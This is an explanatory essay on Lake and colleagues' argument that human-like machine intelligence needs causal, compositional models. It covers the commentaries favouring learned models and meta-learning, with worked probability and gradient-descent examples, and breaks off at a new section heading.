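# Compositional and Causal Models as a Standard for Machine Intelligence: Lake and Colleagues' Argument

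## Pattern recognition and model building: the background

Cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what a machine has to learn before its intelligence counts as human-like. In an influential 2016 paper, *Building machines that learn and think like people*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that people learn by building causal models of the world out of reusable parts, whereas the neural networks of the day mostly learned to recognise patterns. Their argument matters only if two learners can reach the same score on a task and still differ in what they have learned.

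Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and his geometry predicted their positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton's laws yield the same ellipses, but they can also be used to calculate things that Kepler's geometry cannot, such as the force on a planet at a given moment. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this contrast with a neural network. They simulated many solar systems and trained the network to predict each planet's next position, which it did accurately even for solar systems absent from its training. Then they trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces. Its force predictions were poor, and the law of gravitation that best summarised them was nonsensical and varied with the subset of data used. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, reports that training on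 as many as 20 billion tokens (the small units into which such data are cut) did not help. It looks for the cause in the network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

Networks can also produce the same output but differ internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw the same picture of a skull by computing a colour for every point from its coordinates. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search in which people bred pictures by picking the ones they found interesting. Another learned by conventional training to copy the finished picture. The evolved network is built from clean, reusable parts, while the trained one is tangled, and varying the evolved network's connection weights gave much better control over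 the skull's features. A network that draws one picture is far simpler than a useful system, and the researchers offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

Some internal differences matter little, though. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of digit classifiers from identical starting weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned the two groups in the opposite order, and both then received the same long training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, at 97% or above, but the partners still represented the digits differently and disagreed about roughly 3% of the images. When Mutlu fitted new classifiers to these representations, the two training orders led to about the same accuracy with 500 labelled examples per digit, and to a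 gap of roughly half a percentage point with 50. An internal difference matters when it affects what a learner can go on to do, for instance with little data or with a new kind of question.

Lake and colleagues distinguished pattern recognition from model building. Pattern recognition is learning to predict a label, a value or an action from features of the input. Model building is learning by constructing a representation of how the data come about, which the learner can then use to explain, imagine and plan.

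### Neural networks and image classifiers

A neural network is a collection of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds the products, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The units are arranged in layers. An input layer receives data such as the pixels of an image, hidden layers transform it, and an output layer returns a label or an action. Deep learning uses networks with at least one hidden layer, and often dozens.

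Such a network learns by changing its weights, usually by gradient descent: work out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols,

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w,

where w is a weight, E the error and η the size of the step. Take the smallest possible network, a single weight that turns an input x into the prediction wx. Let the input be 2 and the correct answer 6, measure the error as the squared difference, and start from w = 1. The prediction is 2, the error is 16, and the gradient, 2(wx − 6)x, is −16. With a step size of 0.1 the weight rises to 2.6 and the error drops to 0.64. The next step takes the weight to 2.92, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3. Backpropagation is the method that computes these gradients through many layers. Nothing in the procedure dictates how the network should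 represent its subject, so long as the error falls.

The excitement about neural networks in the mid-2010s began with image recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues used a convolutional network to nearly halve the best previous error rate on the hardest object-recognition benchmark of the time. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every location in an image, so an edge detector that is useful in one corner also works in the others. By 2016 networks of this type were approaching human accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their best error rate was about 0.2% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 6,000 training images of each digit. Lake and colleagues accepted these scores but doubted that the networks achieved them in the way people do.

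### Generative models and Bayes' rule

An image classifier of this kind is a discriminative model. Given an image X, it computes the probability of each label y directly, written P(y | X). A generative model starts from the other end. It specifies P(X | y), how probable each image is given the label, along with P(y), how common each label is. Bayes' rule then recovers the classification:

P(y | X) = P(X | y) · P(y) / P(X).

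Suppose that 40% of handwritten sevens have a cross-bar, that 2% of ones do, and that ones and sevens are equally common. If a digit that must be a one or a seven has a cross-bar, the probability that it is a seven is 0.40 × 0.5 divided by (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5), or about 95%. If ones were three times as common as sevens, the probability would be about 87%. A generative model like this one can also produce new examples, which a discriminative model cannot. About 40% of the sevens it produced would have a cross-bar.

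Lake and colleagues call a generative model causal if its steps resemble, at an abstract level, the real process that produces the data. A program that draws a seven stroke by stroke with a simulated pen fits this definition. A network that turns random numbers into a convincing image of a seven is also generative, but its steps have little in common with handwriting. Lake and colleagues treat this resemblance as a matter of degree, and even their own pen-stroke model could be more faithful to the real process.

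### Reinforcement learning, the DQN and AlphaGo

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives rewards, and has to find out which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Model-free methods learn this directly, while model-based methods learn how each action changes the situation and use that knowledge to plan.

A commuter who has timed two routes, 20 minutes by the bridge and 30 by the tunnel, can choose well using only those two numbers. If the radio reports one morning that the bridge is shut, a commuter who relied only on the stored times would keep choosing the bridge until a few wasted trips changed those times. A commuter with a map of the city could replan before leaving home, but planning takes time, while looking up a number takes almost none. Lake and colleagues reviewed evidence that people combine both kinds of learning.

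In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which was model-free. It combined a convolutional network with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected from taking action a in situation s and choosing optimally thereafter. The network took the screen pixels of an Atari video game as input and learned from the game's score. It had the same design for every game but was trained separately on each, for hundreds of hours of play. It reached human level or better on 29 of 49 games. It did badly at Frostbite, which requires planning several moves ahead. Frostbite became one of Lake and colleagues' two test cases, along with learning to recognise and draw new handwritten characters.

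In March 2016 another DeepMind system, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It combined convolutional networks, which picked out promising moves, with a search through the positions that might follow. AlphaGo is hard to classify as either pattern recognition or model building, the two categories Lake and colleagues use. Its search used an explicit model of Go, but its engineers had supplied the rules, along with hand-chosen features such as how many stones a move would capture. A system can therefore plan with a model it has not learned. The term "world model", meaning a system's internal representation of how its environment behaves, covers both learned and supplied models.

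### Large language models

The leading AI systems of late 2026 grew out of large language models, which played no part in the 2016 argument. A large language model is a very large neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. After "The glass fell off the table and", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "broke" and a very low one to "sang". Most of the training uses gradient descent to reduce the errors in these predictions over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. A user can give the model a new task by describing it or including a few examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a foundation model, the broader class that includes language models, as a learning algorithm that takes in a set of examples and returns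 a way of predicting new ones.

A language model is generative by the definitions above, since it assigns probabilities to texts and can write new ones. The definitions don't settle whether it also contains a model of the things the texts are about, which is the question about Kepler and Newton on a much larger scale. In 2016 Lake and colleagues wrote that machine abilities in language lagged "strikingly" behind people's. That is no longer true, and their claims about what networks could not do are best read as applying to the networks of 2016.

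### Two older traditions

The dispute is older than deep learning. Symbolic AI, whose pioneers included Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky, and much of cognitive science treat thinking as operations on structured expressions such as rules, grammars and programs. Parallel distributed processing (PDP), a movement led by David Rumelhart and James McClelland in the 1980s, treats thinking as activity spread over networks of simple units, with little knowledge built in at the start. Its proponents see rules and grammars as useful but potentially misleading descriptions of what emerges from the network. In a well-known example from 1986, a network learned to form the past tense of English verbs as if it had learned a rule. Critics, including Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, argued that such networks could not explain how thoughts combine. Lake and colleagues drew on both traditions. They wanted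 the finished machine to include neural networks, and they noted that some of the original PDP work was closer to model building than later image classifiers were. Some of their critics thought the proposal was too close to symbolic AI, while others thought it was not symbolic enough.

### The article, its argument and the replies

Brenden Lake of New York University, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Samuel Gershman of Harvard released their article as a preprint in April 2016. Catalogue records date the journal version to November of that year, but it belongs to the 2017 volume of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, so citations give either year. The journal prints major articles together with replies from other researchers. The 27 commentaries on this article appeared in November 2017 with a response from the four, and the article, commentaries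 and response together fill 72 pages. In the response, *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) grouped the main disagreements under three old disputes: nature against nurture, coherent theories against fragments of theories, and symbolic against sub-symbolic representations.

In outline, the argument of the original article runs as follows.

1. People learn new concepts and tasks from far less data than the neural networks of 2016 needed, and they can put what they learn to uses for which they never trained.
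2. The best explanation is that people build causal models by combining reusable parts (compositionality), that they start from an early grasp of objects and of other people's minds, and that they use experience of earlier tasks to learn new ones faster (learning-to-learn).
3. The networks of 2016 mostly learned to predict labels, values or actions, and lacked most of these ingredients.
4. Machines that are to learn and think like people will therefore need the ingredients too.

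The conclusion applies only to AI modelled on human cognition. Lake and colleagues call engineering AI without drawing on it "perfectly reasonable". The conclusion also does not rule out neural networks. Lake and colleagues describe themselves as "agnostic" about where the ingredients come from, so a machine might satisfy the conclusion whether it learned them or its designers built them in.

Unlike Lake and colleagues, who remain agnostic, some researchers argue that networks should learn their own models. *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a commentary by 19 researchers at DeepMind, accepts Lake and colleagues' list of ingredients and agrees that human-like learning depends on rich internal models. But it gives priority to autonomy, arguing that a system should build its models and work out how to use them with as little hand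 engineering as possible. *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* (Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues, 2017), from the PDP tradition, goes further and argues that committing to compositional representations at all has many drawbacks. It instead proposes learning in deep networks as a source of the ability to build on prior knowledge.

A third group disputes the second premise's picture of the human mind, arguing that people's models are partial, relational or social. Chater and Oaksford compare human knowledge to case law, a loose collection of reusable precedents with no single theory behind it. Davis and Marcus find the proposed models too causal and too complete to cover much of everyday reasoning. Forbus and Gentner emphasize relations and the analogies between them. Tessler, Goodman and Frank argue that much of what a person knows comes from other people and could not be worked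 out alone in a lifetime.

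## Lake and colleagues' case for causal, compositional models

A person who sees one photograph of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle, such as a Segway, can pick out other examples from among similar-looking machines, sketch new versions, divide the vehicle into its main parts, and combine it with familiar vehicles to invent another. Lake and colleagues use this case to illustrate how much people learn from little data. They argue that these abilities "come for free" once the person has a model of the vehicle. The image classifiers of 2016 trained on hundreds or thousands of photographs of each category and learned only to name that category.

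Their explanation has six ingredients. Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology are the "start-up software" that infants already have. Compositionality, causality and learning-to-learn explain how people build new models from a few examples, and fast inference explains how they use them in real time.

### Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology

Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding that objects persist when out of sight, move along continuous paths, hold together and do not pass through one another. Infants have such expectations by two months of age. These expectations make later learning easier because they rule out most of what might happen. Someone looking at the photograph assumes, with no evidence from the picture, that the post will move with the platform and that the vehicle will still exist after a bus passes in front of it.

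Lake and colleagues favour the hypothesis that the mind predicts physical events with something like the physics engine of a video game. The engine sets up a rough scene, with approximate masses and friction, and simulates the next few moments. It replaces objects with simple shapes and predicts in large time steps, but it can be used to answer questions it wasn't prepared for, such as what would happen if a post were made of lead. A pattern recogniser might need new features or new training for each such question.

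After training on at least 100,000 scenes, some networks in 2016 could already make physical judgements, such as whether a small tower of blocks would fall. Lake and colleagues doubted that these networks had learned physics in general, and they proposed a test. If a network that predicts the paths of balls bouncing in a box has learned something like Newtonian mechanics, it should also cope with more balls, objects of other shapes and a tilted box. Vafa and colleagues' planetary network, which predicted orbits accurately but forces badly, later failed a similar test.

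Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have beliefs and goals, and choose sensible ways to achieve those goals. Suppose that Ann walks towards a box and Bob steps in her way. A learner that relies on visual cues might follow the rule that blocking someone is hostile. But if the box contains something dangerous and Ann does not know it, Bob is protecting her. If she knows and wants it anyway, he is being paternalistic. The learner would have to add an exception to its rule for each case like these. A learner with a model of agents can instead change Ann's beliefs or desires in the model and work out the consequences.

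The formal version of this idea is inverse planning. A planning algorithm calculates which actions suit a given goal, and Bayes' rule then works back from the actions to the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Say that a rider bound for the café turns left nine times in ten, that a rider bound for the station does so three times in ten, and that the two goals are equally likely beforehand. A left turn then makes the café 75% probable. The same reasoning helps people to learn by watching. An onlooker who sees the rider lean forward whenever the road is clear, and who assumes that the rider wants to go faster, can guess what leaning does without ever getting on.

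Nobody had yet applied deep networks to scenes that require inferences about goals and social relations. Lake and colleagues expected that networks could learn useful cues and, with a very large number of examples, might even approximate an infant's judgements. But they doubted that such a network would still work when goals and beliefs changed, unless it had acquired those concepts.

### Compositionality

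Compositionality means building new representations by combining parts from a finite set. In the new vehicle, a platform connects two wheels and supports a post that holds the handlebars. A viewer already knows these parts from cars, scooters, motorcycles and unicycles, so only the arrangement is new.

A few kinds of parts can be combined into many different objects. With ten kinds of part and five ways of attaching one part to the next, there are 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 possible objects made of a chain of two parts, and 500 × 5 × 10 = 25,000 made of a chain of three. Someone who knows the ten parts and five attachments can represent any of these objects. They will also tend to see an unfamiliar object as one of them, which is a strong inductive bias.

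Lake and colleagues granted that the networks of 2016 had "at least a limited notion of compositionality". The deeper layers of an image classifier respond to part-like features, and a new type of object can activate a new combination of them. But a list of active features does not describe how the parts fit together. A vehicle and a heap of its parts might activate much the same features. They argued that a full account of compositionality needs explicit representations of objects, their identity and the relations between them.

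### Causality and the causality spectrum

Combining parts freely also produces nonsense, such as a vehicle with its handlebars under the wheels. Lake and colleagues describe causal knowledge as the "glue" that makes some combinations coherent. Handlebars are within reach because the rider has to hold on to them. Causal knowledge also determines which features matter to a concept. In an example borrowed from the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, money and wood are both flammable, but people associate flammability more closely with wood because of what wood is used for. Experiments also show that people's knowledge of how a category's features cause one another changes how they classify new examples, and that the way they learn to write an unfamiliar character affects how they later perceive it.

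Lake and colleagues place generative models on a "causality spectrum" according to how closely their steps resemble the real process that produces the data. At one end is the variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates a handwritten digit by passing random numbers through layers that convert them into the brightness of each pixel. The digits can look convincing, but none of the steps corresponds to putting a pen on paper, moving it or lifting it. DRAW, a network that Karol Gregor and colleagues published in 2015, builds an image in stages through a moving window. This is somewhat more like drawing, though the window is a crude substitute for a pen. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the pen-stroke model that Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in 2015, is not a realistic model of the hand's muscles, but it does assemble small movements into strokes and strokes into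 characters.

Where a model falls on this spectrum matters even when its pictures look right. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels high and one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, 40 pixels change, the 20 it leaves and the 20 it enters. Adding a short bar across the stroke might change only five or six pixels, but it takes an extra movement of the pen and may turn the character into a different one. Someone who thinks in strokes can tell from a single example which difference is likely to matter. A network that works on pixels can learn this from many examples, and a convolutional network has some tolerance of shifts built in. A causal model therefore has the greatest advantage when there are few examples.

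Lake and colleagues argued that the generative networks of the time were not more causal because their training included no data about how people produce characters and did not reward them for discovering the true process. Networks that captioned photographs had a related weakness. They often named the main objects correctly but missed the forces at work, the mental states of the people or the causal relations between the objects.

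### Learning-to-learn and reusable parts

One photograph cannot show how much vehicles of a given kind differ from one another. The usual estimate of variance divides by n − 1, which is zero for a single example, so it gives no answer. People still expect that another example may be a different colour and will probably not have five wheels. They must have learned this from other vehicles. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow introduced the term "learning-to-learn" for this use of earlier experience.

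A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by learning about individual categories and about categories in general at the same time. After training on many kinds of vehicle, the model has a prior (the probabilities it starts from before it receives new evidence) in which colour varies freely within a kind but the number of wheels hardly varies. It then needs the first example of a new kind only to learn that kind's specifics.

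Neural networks could also transfer learning, for instance by reusing visual features learned from one set of objects to recognise another. Lake and colleagues judged that this had not yet produced systems that learned new tasks as quickly and flexibly as people do. They attributed this to how networks stored what they had learned. Features that distinguish photographs of bicycles from those of cars may help a network recognise a new vehicle. They are much less useful for working out how it moves, because the original task never required the network to represent that wheels roll or that motors drive them. If a learner instead stores "wheel", "motor", "attached to" and "powered by" as separate causal parts, it can reuse each one independently. It can immediately apply what it learned about wheels from bicycles to the new vehicle, and reuse anything it now learns about balancing on two side-by-side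 wheels when it meets the next one.

In Lake and colleagues' account, the three ingredients work together. Compositionality supplies parts that a learner can reuse, causality limits how those parts can sensibly combine, and learning-to-learn adds new parts. They argued that training a conventional network on many related tasks "may not be sufficient" if the network does not store what it learns in a compositional and causal form.

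Their best evidence is BPL, which reuses pen movements and relations between strokes from familiar alphabets and learns how much characters typically vary. But Lake and colleagues acknowledge that BPL's designers built in some of the important structure. Its success therefore shows how reusable causal parts can help a learner that has them, but not how a learner could acquire them. Lake and colleagues are even more tentative about people, writing that "we think people might be similar".

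### Fast inference

Rich models are slow to use. People can take in a new scene in a fraction of a second, but finding the program that best explains an image may involve searching an enormous number of candidates. The neural networks of 2016 were fast because they gave an answer in one pass through their layers. Lake and colleagues thought AI lacked a way to combine this speed with a rich model.

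Sampling lets a learner avoid considering every hypothesis about how the vehicle works. The learner can draw 100 hypotheses at random from its prior knowledge and discard those that do not fit the photograph. If 25 survive and 20 of them include a motor, the probability of a motor is about 80%. Psychologists have used similar sampling to explain why children's answers vary from one occasion to the next. But sampling works badly when good hypotheses are rare. If one hypothesis in a million fits, finding it takes a million draws on average. People seem to search in a more guided way. For example, even someone with no idea where the Pacific is deepest knows that the answer is a place on a map.

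Amortised inference could provide such guidance by doing much of the computation in advance and reusing it across many problems. First, a generative model generates vehicles and a picture of each. A neural network then trains on these pairs to predict a vehicle's structure from its picture. Given a real photograph, the network proposes a structure at once, which a slower procedure can check or refine. If training takes 100 hours and saves ten minutes of search per photograph, the time saved equals the training time after 600 photographs.

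The network in this arrangement is a pattern recogniser, but the patterns it learns are the results of inference in a causal model. If people do something similar, their answers to different problems should be correlated, because the problems share computations. Lake and colleagues cite some evidence of this from Gershman and Noah Goodman.

Planning has the same conflict between speed and flexibility, and the brain appears to use both fast, model-free control and flexible, model-based control. The firing of certain dopamine neurons closely tracks the difference between expected and received reward, which model-free methods use to update their estimates. Other evidence suggests that the brain has a "cognitive map" that supports planning. The two kinds of control can cooperate. A commuter with a map of the city could imagine journeys in the evening and correct the stored travel time for each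 route, then use those times to choose a route quickly the next morning. Richard Sutton proposed an algorithm of this type in 1990, in which a model generates simulated experience for a model-free learner. Lake and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar while dreaming or resting. One experiment found that model-based behaviour becomes automatic with training, as this account predicts.

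### The limits of the proposal

Lake and colleagues stay agnostic about which ingredients are innate because an ability that appears early in infancy can support later learning, such as learning to write or to play a video game, whether it came from genes, experience or both. This agnosticism made the proposal acceptable to more people but also harder to refute, since a network that learned all six ingredients from raw data would count in its favour.

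Lake and colleagues also give neural networks a positive role. A network can propose hypotheses for a structured model to check, or can be the causal model itself if it has the right ingredients. These ingredients don't require symbols in the traditional sense. In their 2017 response, they suggest that a network could start with little more than a representation of objects, meaning chunks of matter that move as wholes.

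Lake and colleagues also limit their comparison with machines to the kinds of concept that children learn as the meanings of words. People learn logarithms and the structure of DNA slowly, and Lake and colleagues accept that machines were already better at tasks such as combing through financial data. Their argument leaves aside AI that does not imitate people, but they quote the textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds.

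### The 2017 prediction

The response to the commentaries goes beyond the original article's agnostic position by making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Replying to Botvinick and colleagues' call for minimal hand engineering, Lake and colleagues wrote that real versions of three ingredients (compositionality and both kinds of start-up software) were "unlikely to emerge from gradient-based learning in a relatively generic neural network".

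Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights but leaves its architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections, fixed. The right representations might need a different architecture, and small changes to weights cannot add a new kind of memory or layer. Evolution did search over structures, but it took millions of years and countless dead ends. In AI, researchers were doing most of that searching themselves. Lake and colleagues thought that a machine might need a demanding, evolution-like search over architectures, so they preferred to start with some of the ingredients in place.

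A natural objection is that a large network contains many smaller ones, since setting a weight to zero has the same effect as removing a connection. Gradient descent can therefore change a network's effective structure to some extent. Whether it finds useful structures in practice is an empirical question, and may depend on the training as much as on the architecture.

Lake himself has since contributed evidence for that possibility. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that networks often fail at human-like learning because conventional training never rewards it. The remedy they review is metalearning, in which the network practises on a long series of small learning problems. To practise learning from one example, it might receive one labelled picture each of a Segway and several other objects,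 followed by unlabelled pictures to classify. The labels can change from problem to problem, so memorising them is no use. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

p_θ(correct answers | examples, questions)

across all the problems. Networks trained in this way have learned new image categories from a few examples and have combined known words in new ways, with no change to the basic architectures of contemporary AI.

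These results weaken the prediction about compositionality, because the method uses gradient descent and fairly standard networks, but they do not overturn it. Irie and Lake point out that people usually have to design the practice problems, and that the trained networks are unlikely to generalise to very different problems. They also knew of no successful metalearning model trained on the kind and amount of experience a child has. Their review does not cover intuitive physics or intuitive psychology.

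Tenenbaum has moved in the other direction, toward a stronger position on innateness than he took with his three co-authors. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he writes that the capacity to model the world does not "simply emerge" from learning to predict patterns in sensory data, and that brains have it from the start. He doubts that ever more data and computing power are the best route to human-like intelligence, though he calls the attempt "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars".

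### Three separate claims

The case for causal, compositional models combines three claims, about people, networks and engineering, and each needs its own evidence.

The descriptive claim is that people think by building and using causal, compositional models. Only evidence about people can settle it, since a machine that succeeds by other means would not show how people think. The claim has also changed. Tenenbaum now proposes that people assemble a small model for each situation from fragments of earlier ones, with only the variables that seem relevant, rather than carrying one giant model of the world in their heads. This brings him closer to Chater and Oaksford, who had compared human knowledge to a loose collection of precedents.

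The claim that neural networks lack these models needs to be tested again on the language models and multimodal systems of late 2026. A current system can name the parts of a Segway and suggest new designs, but its training data included many examples of Segways, so this is weak evidence about whether it can learn a concept from one example. Tenenbaum still sees a deficit and points to uneven performance. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME, a hard American contest for high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, and uneven scores are only indirect evidence about what a system represents.

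The engineering claim is that machines would gain from the ingredients. It could be false even if the other two claims were true, because more data and computing power might achieve the same results at lower cost. It is also in slight tension with Lake and colleagues' restriction to human-like AI. They expected the ingredients to make systems "significantly more powerful", and they listed practical uses such as helping self-driving cars handle unusual roadworks for which little training data exists.

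Tenenbaum and his collaborators have built a prototype that tests the engineering claim on a small scale. It reads a description of team races, such as Val and Gale losing to Sam and Kay, and a question, such as how strong Sam is. A language model translates both into code. It then proposes factors that might matter, such as each athlete's strength and their effort in a particular race, and writes them into a small probabilistic program. Bayesian inference on this program produces the answer. If someone adds that Ness has just had an energy drink, the system can extend the program to include it. The prototype's judgements were closer to people's than those of the language model alone. Tenenbaum describes the work as preliminary. It also depends heavily on the kind of learning he doubts, because the knowledge of which factors matter comes from a language model trained to predict text.

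## The case for letting networks learn their own models

Several of the 2017 commentators argued that machines should learn nearly everything they know. Most of these commentators accepted internal models but objected to researchers building them by hand.

### Hand-built models and autonomy

BPL can learn a character from one example partly because its designers knew that people write in strokes. Botvinick and colleagues doubt that this approach extends very far. Physics and psychology, the two domains that Lake and colleagues discuss most, are mature sciences that a designer can borrow from. Nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, architecture, ice skating or Japanese cuisine. Even playing Frostbite, a simple game about building an igloo, draws on knowledge of cold water, polar bears, levels and lives.

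Lake and colleagues had complained that a rival network for drawing characters, by Danilo Rezende and colleagues, needed extensive pre-training. Botvinick and colleagues answered that BPL also depends on pre-training, in the form of the experience its human designers drew on when they chose its parts. This reply makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show which kind of pre-training is better. A designer's knowledge lets the machine learn from far fewer examples, but each new domain needs a designer who understands it. Rezende's network also worked, with no change to its design, on photographs of faces, where BPL's strokes would be no help.

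Botvinick and colleagues' argument for autonomy allows built-in knowledge if it is generic, such as a convolutional network's assumption that the same filter is useful everywhere in an image. They also cite a network by Peter Battaglia and colleagues, whose design assumes only that a scene contains objects that interact. The network learned how particular physical systems behave. It also worked with numbers of objects that were not in its training data, which was one of the tests Lake and colleagues had proposed.

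They also argue that a model should fit the tasks it serves. Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough for most everyday purposes but too crude for particle physics, and a model of everything in full detail would take too much computation to use. A system that learns its own model can adjust the level of detail to its needs. It can also learn when and how to consult the model, which a hand-built model does not specify.

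A model may fit its task too narrowly, as Vafa and colleagues' planetary network did. Botvinick and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that a model should suit the whole range of tasks an agent is likely to meet. That makes the choice of training tasks very important.

### Context, search and implicit models

Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues go further and object to compositional representations themselves. They first argue that such representations handle context badly. "Cut" means different things when the object is grass, a budget or a film, and the right meaning may depend on many details at once. In a network, all of these details can influence one another, while a system of fixed parts needs extra senses and rules.

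Their other complaint is about search. The ten parts and five attachments in the earlier vehicle example allow more than three billion chains of six parts. BPL can manage its search because its designers chose parts that suit handwriting. In more open-ended settings, Hansen and colleagues argue, following a gradient has worked far better than searching through combinations. Amortised inference would shorten the search, but someone or something would still have to supply the parts.

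Hansen and colleagues also ask where the start-up software comes from. Evolution might explain an early grasp of objects, but it can hardly explain knowledge of writing, which people invented recently. In their view, an adult's start-up software for a new task is whatever the adult has learned before, and the DQN had no such history. A person learning chess also learns from more than the final result of each game. They try to predict the opponent's moves, explain positions and hear a teacher's comments, and what they learn has to serve all these purposes. Hansen and colleagues argue that related tasks can support one another, and cite as evidence a network that trained on several pairs of languages and could then translate between pairs for which it had seen no examples.

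Richard Cooper of Birkbeck made a similar point about Lake and colleagues' comparison between the DQN and a human player. The DQN had almost 500 times as much experience of Frostbite, but this figure excludes everything the person had learned before playing the game. Cooper thought that networks with a child's broad, multisensory experience might acquire intuitive physics and psychology, though he called this only a promise. He also expected them to need separate subsystems to set goals, monitor progress and switch strategies.

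Leyla Çağlar and Stephen Hanson of Rutgers University argued that networks already build implicit models. A pitcher would struggle to write down the rules for throwing a fastball, yet a network could learn the skill from a series of throws. The same behaviour can come from different internal representations, so the lack of explicit objects and relations does not prove that a network has no model. Their own evidence is less persuasive. They report that the learning curves of deep networks are closer in shape to human ones than those of single-layer networks are, and that the hidden layers form something like a prototype of each category. But a prototype is a typical example, and it need not describe how the examples come about, as a causal model in Lake and colleagues' sense does.

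### How slow learning produces fast learning

Both the DeepMind and the PDP commentaries rely on meta-learning to explain how a network could learn quickly without hand-built models. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain the mechanism with a biologist who has found a new species of insect. The first three specimens are 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and the biologist wants to predict the length of the next. Assume that the average lengths of species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. After n insects, Bayes' rule predicts a length of

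(10/9 + sum of the lengths/4) / (1/9 + n/4),

where 9 and 4 are the squares of the two standard deviations. The prediction starts at 10 cm and moves to 14.2, 13.3 and then 13.8 cm as the three measurements come in. It ends a little below the specimens' own average of 14.3 cm because most species are smaller.

A network can learn to make nearly the same predictions without anyone giving it this formula. The training repeats four steps:

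1. Pick a species at random and generate a series of insect lengths from it.
2. Feed the lengths to the network one at a time. After each, the network outputs an expected length for the next insect and a standard deviation.
3. Score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the length that actually came next.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to improve the score, and start again with another species.

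The network is recurrent, so the activity of its units after one insect feeds into its processing of the next and serves as a memory. The weights have to work for every species, so they cannot store the length of any particular one. Training slowly adjusts them to store what species have in common and a procedure for learning quickly about a new species by updating the activity after each length. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network still improves its predictions from one insect of a new species to the next because its activity changes.

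In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = −E[Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)],

where xₜ is the t-th observation and E is the average over tasks and their data. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes the same procedure for coins with different biases, and calls it memory-based meta-learning.

The logarithmic score rewards accurate probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50% and −0.76 for 90%. Averaged over all species, no predictions score better than those of Bayes' rule, so training pushes the network towards them. To reach them, the network has to be large enough to represent these predictions, and gradient descent has to find them. Binz and colleagues report a very close match in the insect example, but they know of no guarantee that training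 will produce one, and it has failed to find the best solution in some other cases.

Another form of meta-learning lets the weights change during each new task but looks for a good place to start. For a task k with error Eₖ, the network takes a step such as

θₖ = θ − η∇Eₖ(θ),

where ∇Eₖ(θ) is the gradient of the error. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights θ so that the adapted weights θₖ do well on further examples of the task. In the one-weight network described earlier, each step removed 80% of the distance to the right weight. If the right weight for a new task is 3.5, one step from a starting weight of 1 leaves a gap of 0.5, while one step from 3 leaves a gap of only 0.1. A start of 3 is a good choice if most tasks have answers near 3.

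In both forms, the practice tasks determine the inductive bias. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that practises learning new categories of objects from a few pictures. If the right answers always depend on shape, the network should come to assume that new categories do too. The same pictures should produce a colour bias if the right answers always depend on colour. Meta-learning therefore means the designer does not have to build knowledge into the model, but whoever chooses the tasks may still be supplying it.

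Model-free training can also produce behaviour that looks model-based. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), trained recurrent networks by reinforcement on series of related tasks. One was a two-step task from psychology in which, roughly, a player chooses between two spaceships that each usually fly to their own planet but sometimes go to the other's. If the player takes ship A, lands unexpectedly on ship B's planet and finds treasure, a model-free learner will tend to take ship A again because that choice was rewarded, while a learner with a model of the routes will switch to ship B, which usually goes to that planet. The trained network chose like the model-based learner. This directly supports the claim that networks can learn their own models, though here the model only had to cover two ships and two planets.

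### Meta-learning as a theory of human cognition

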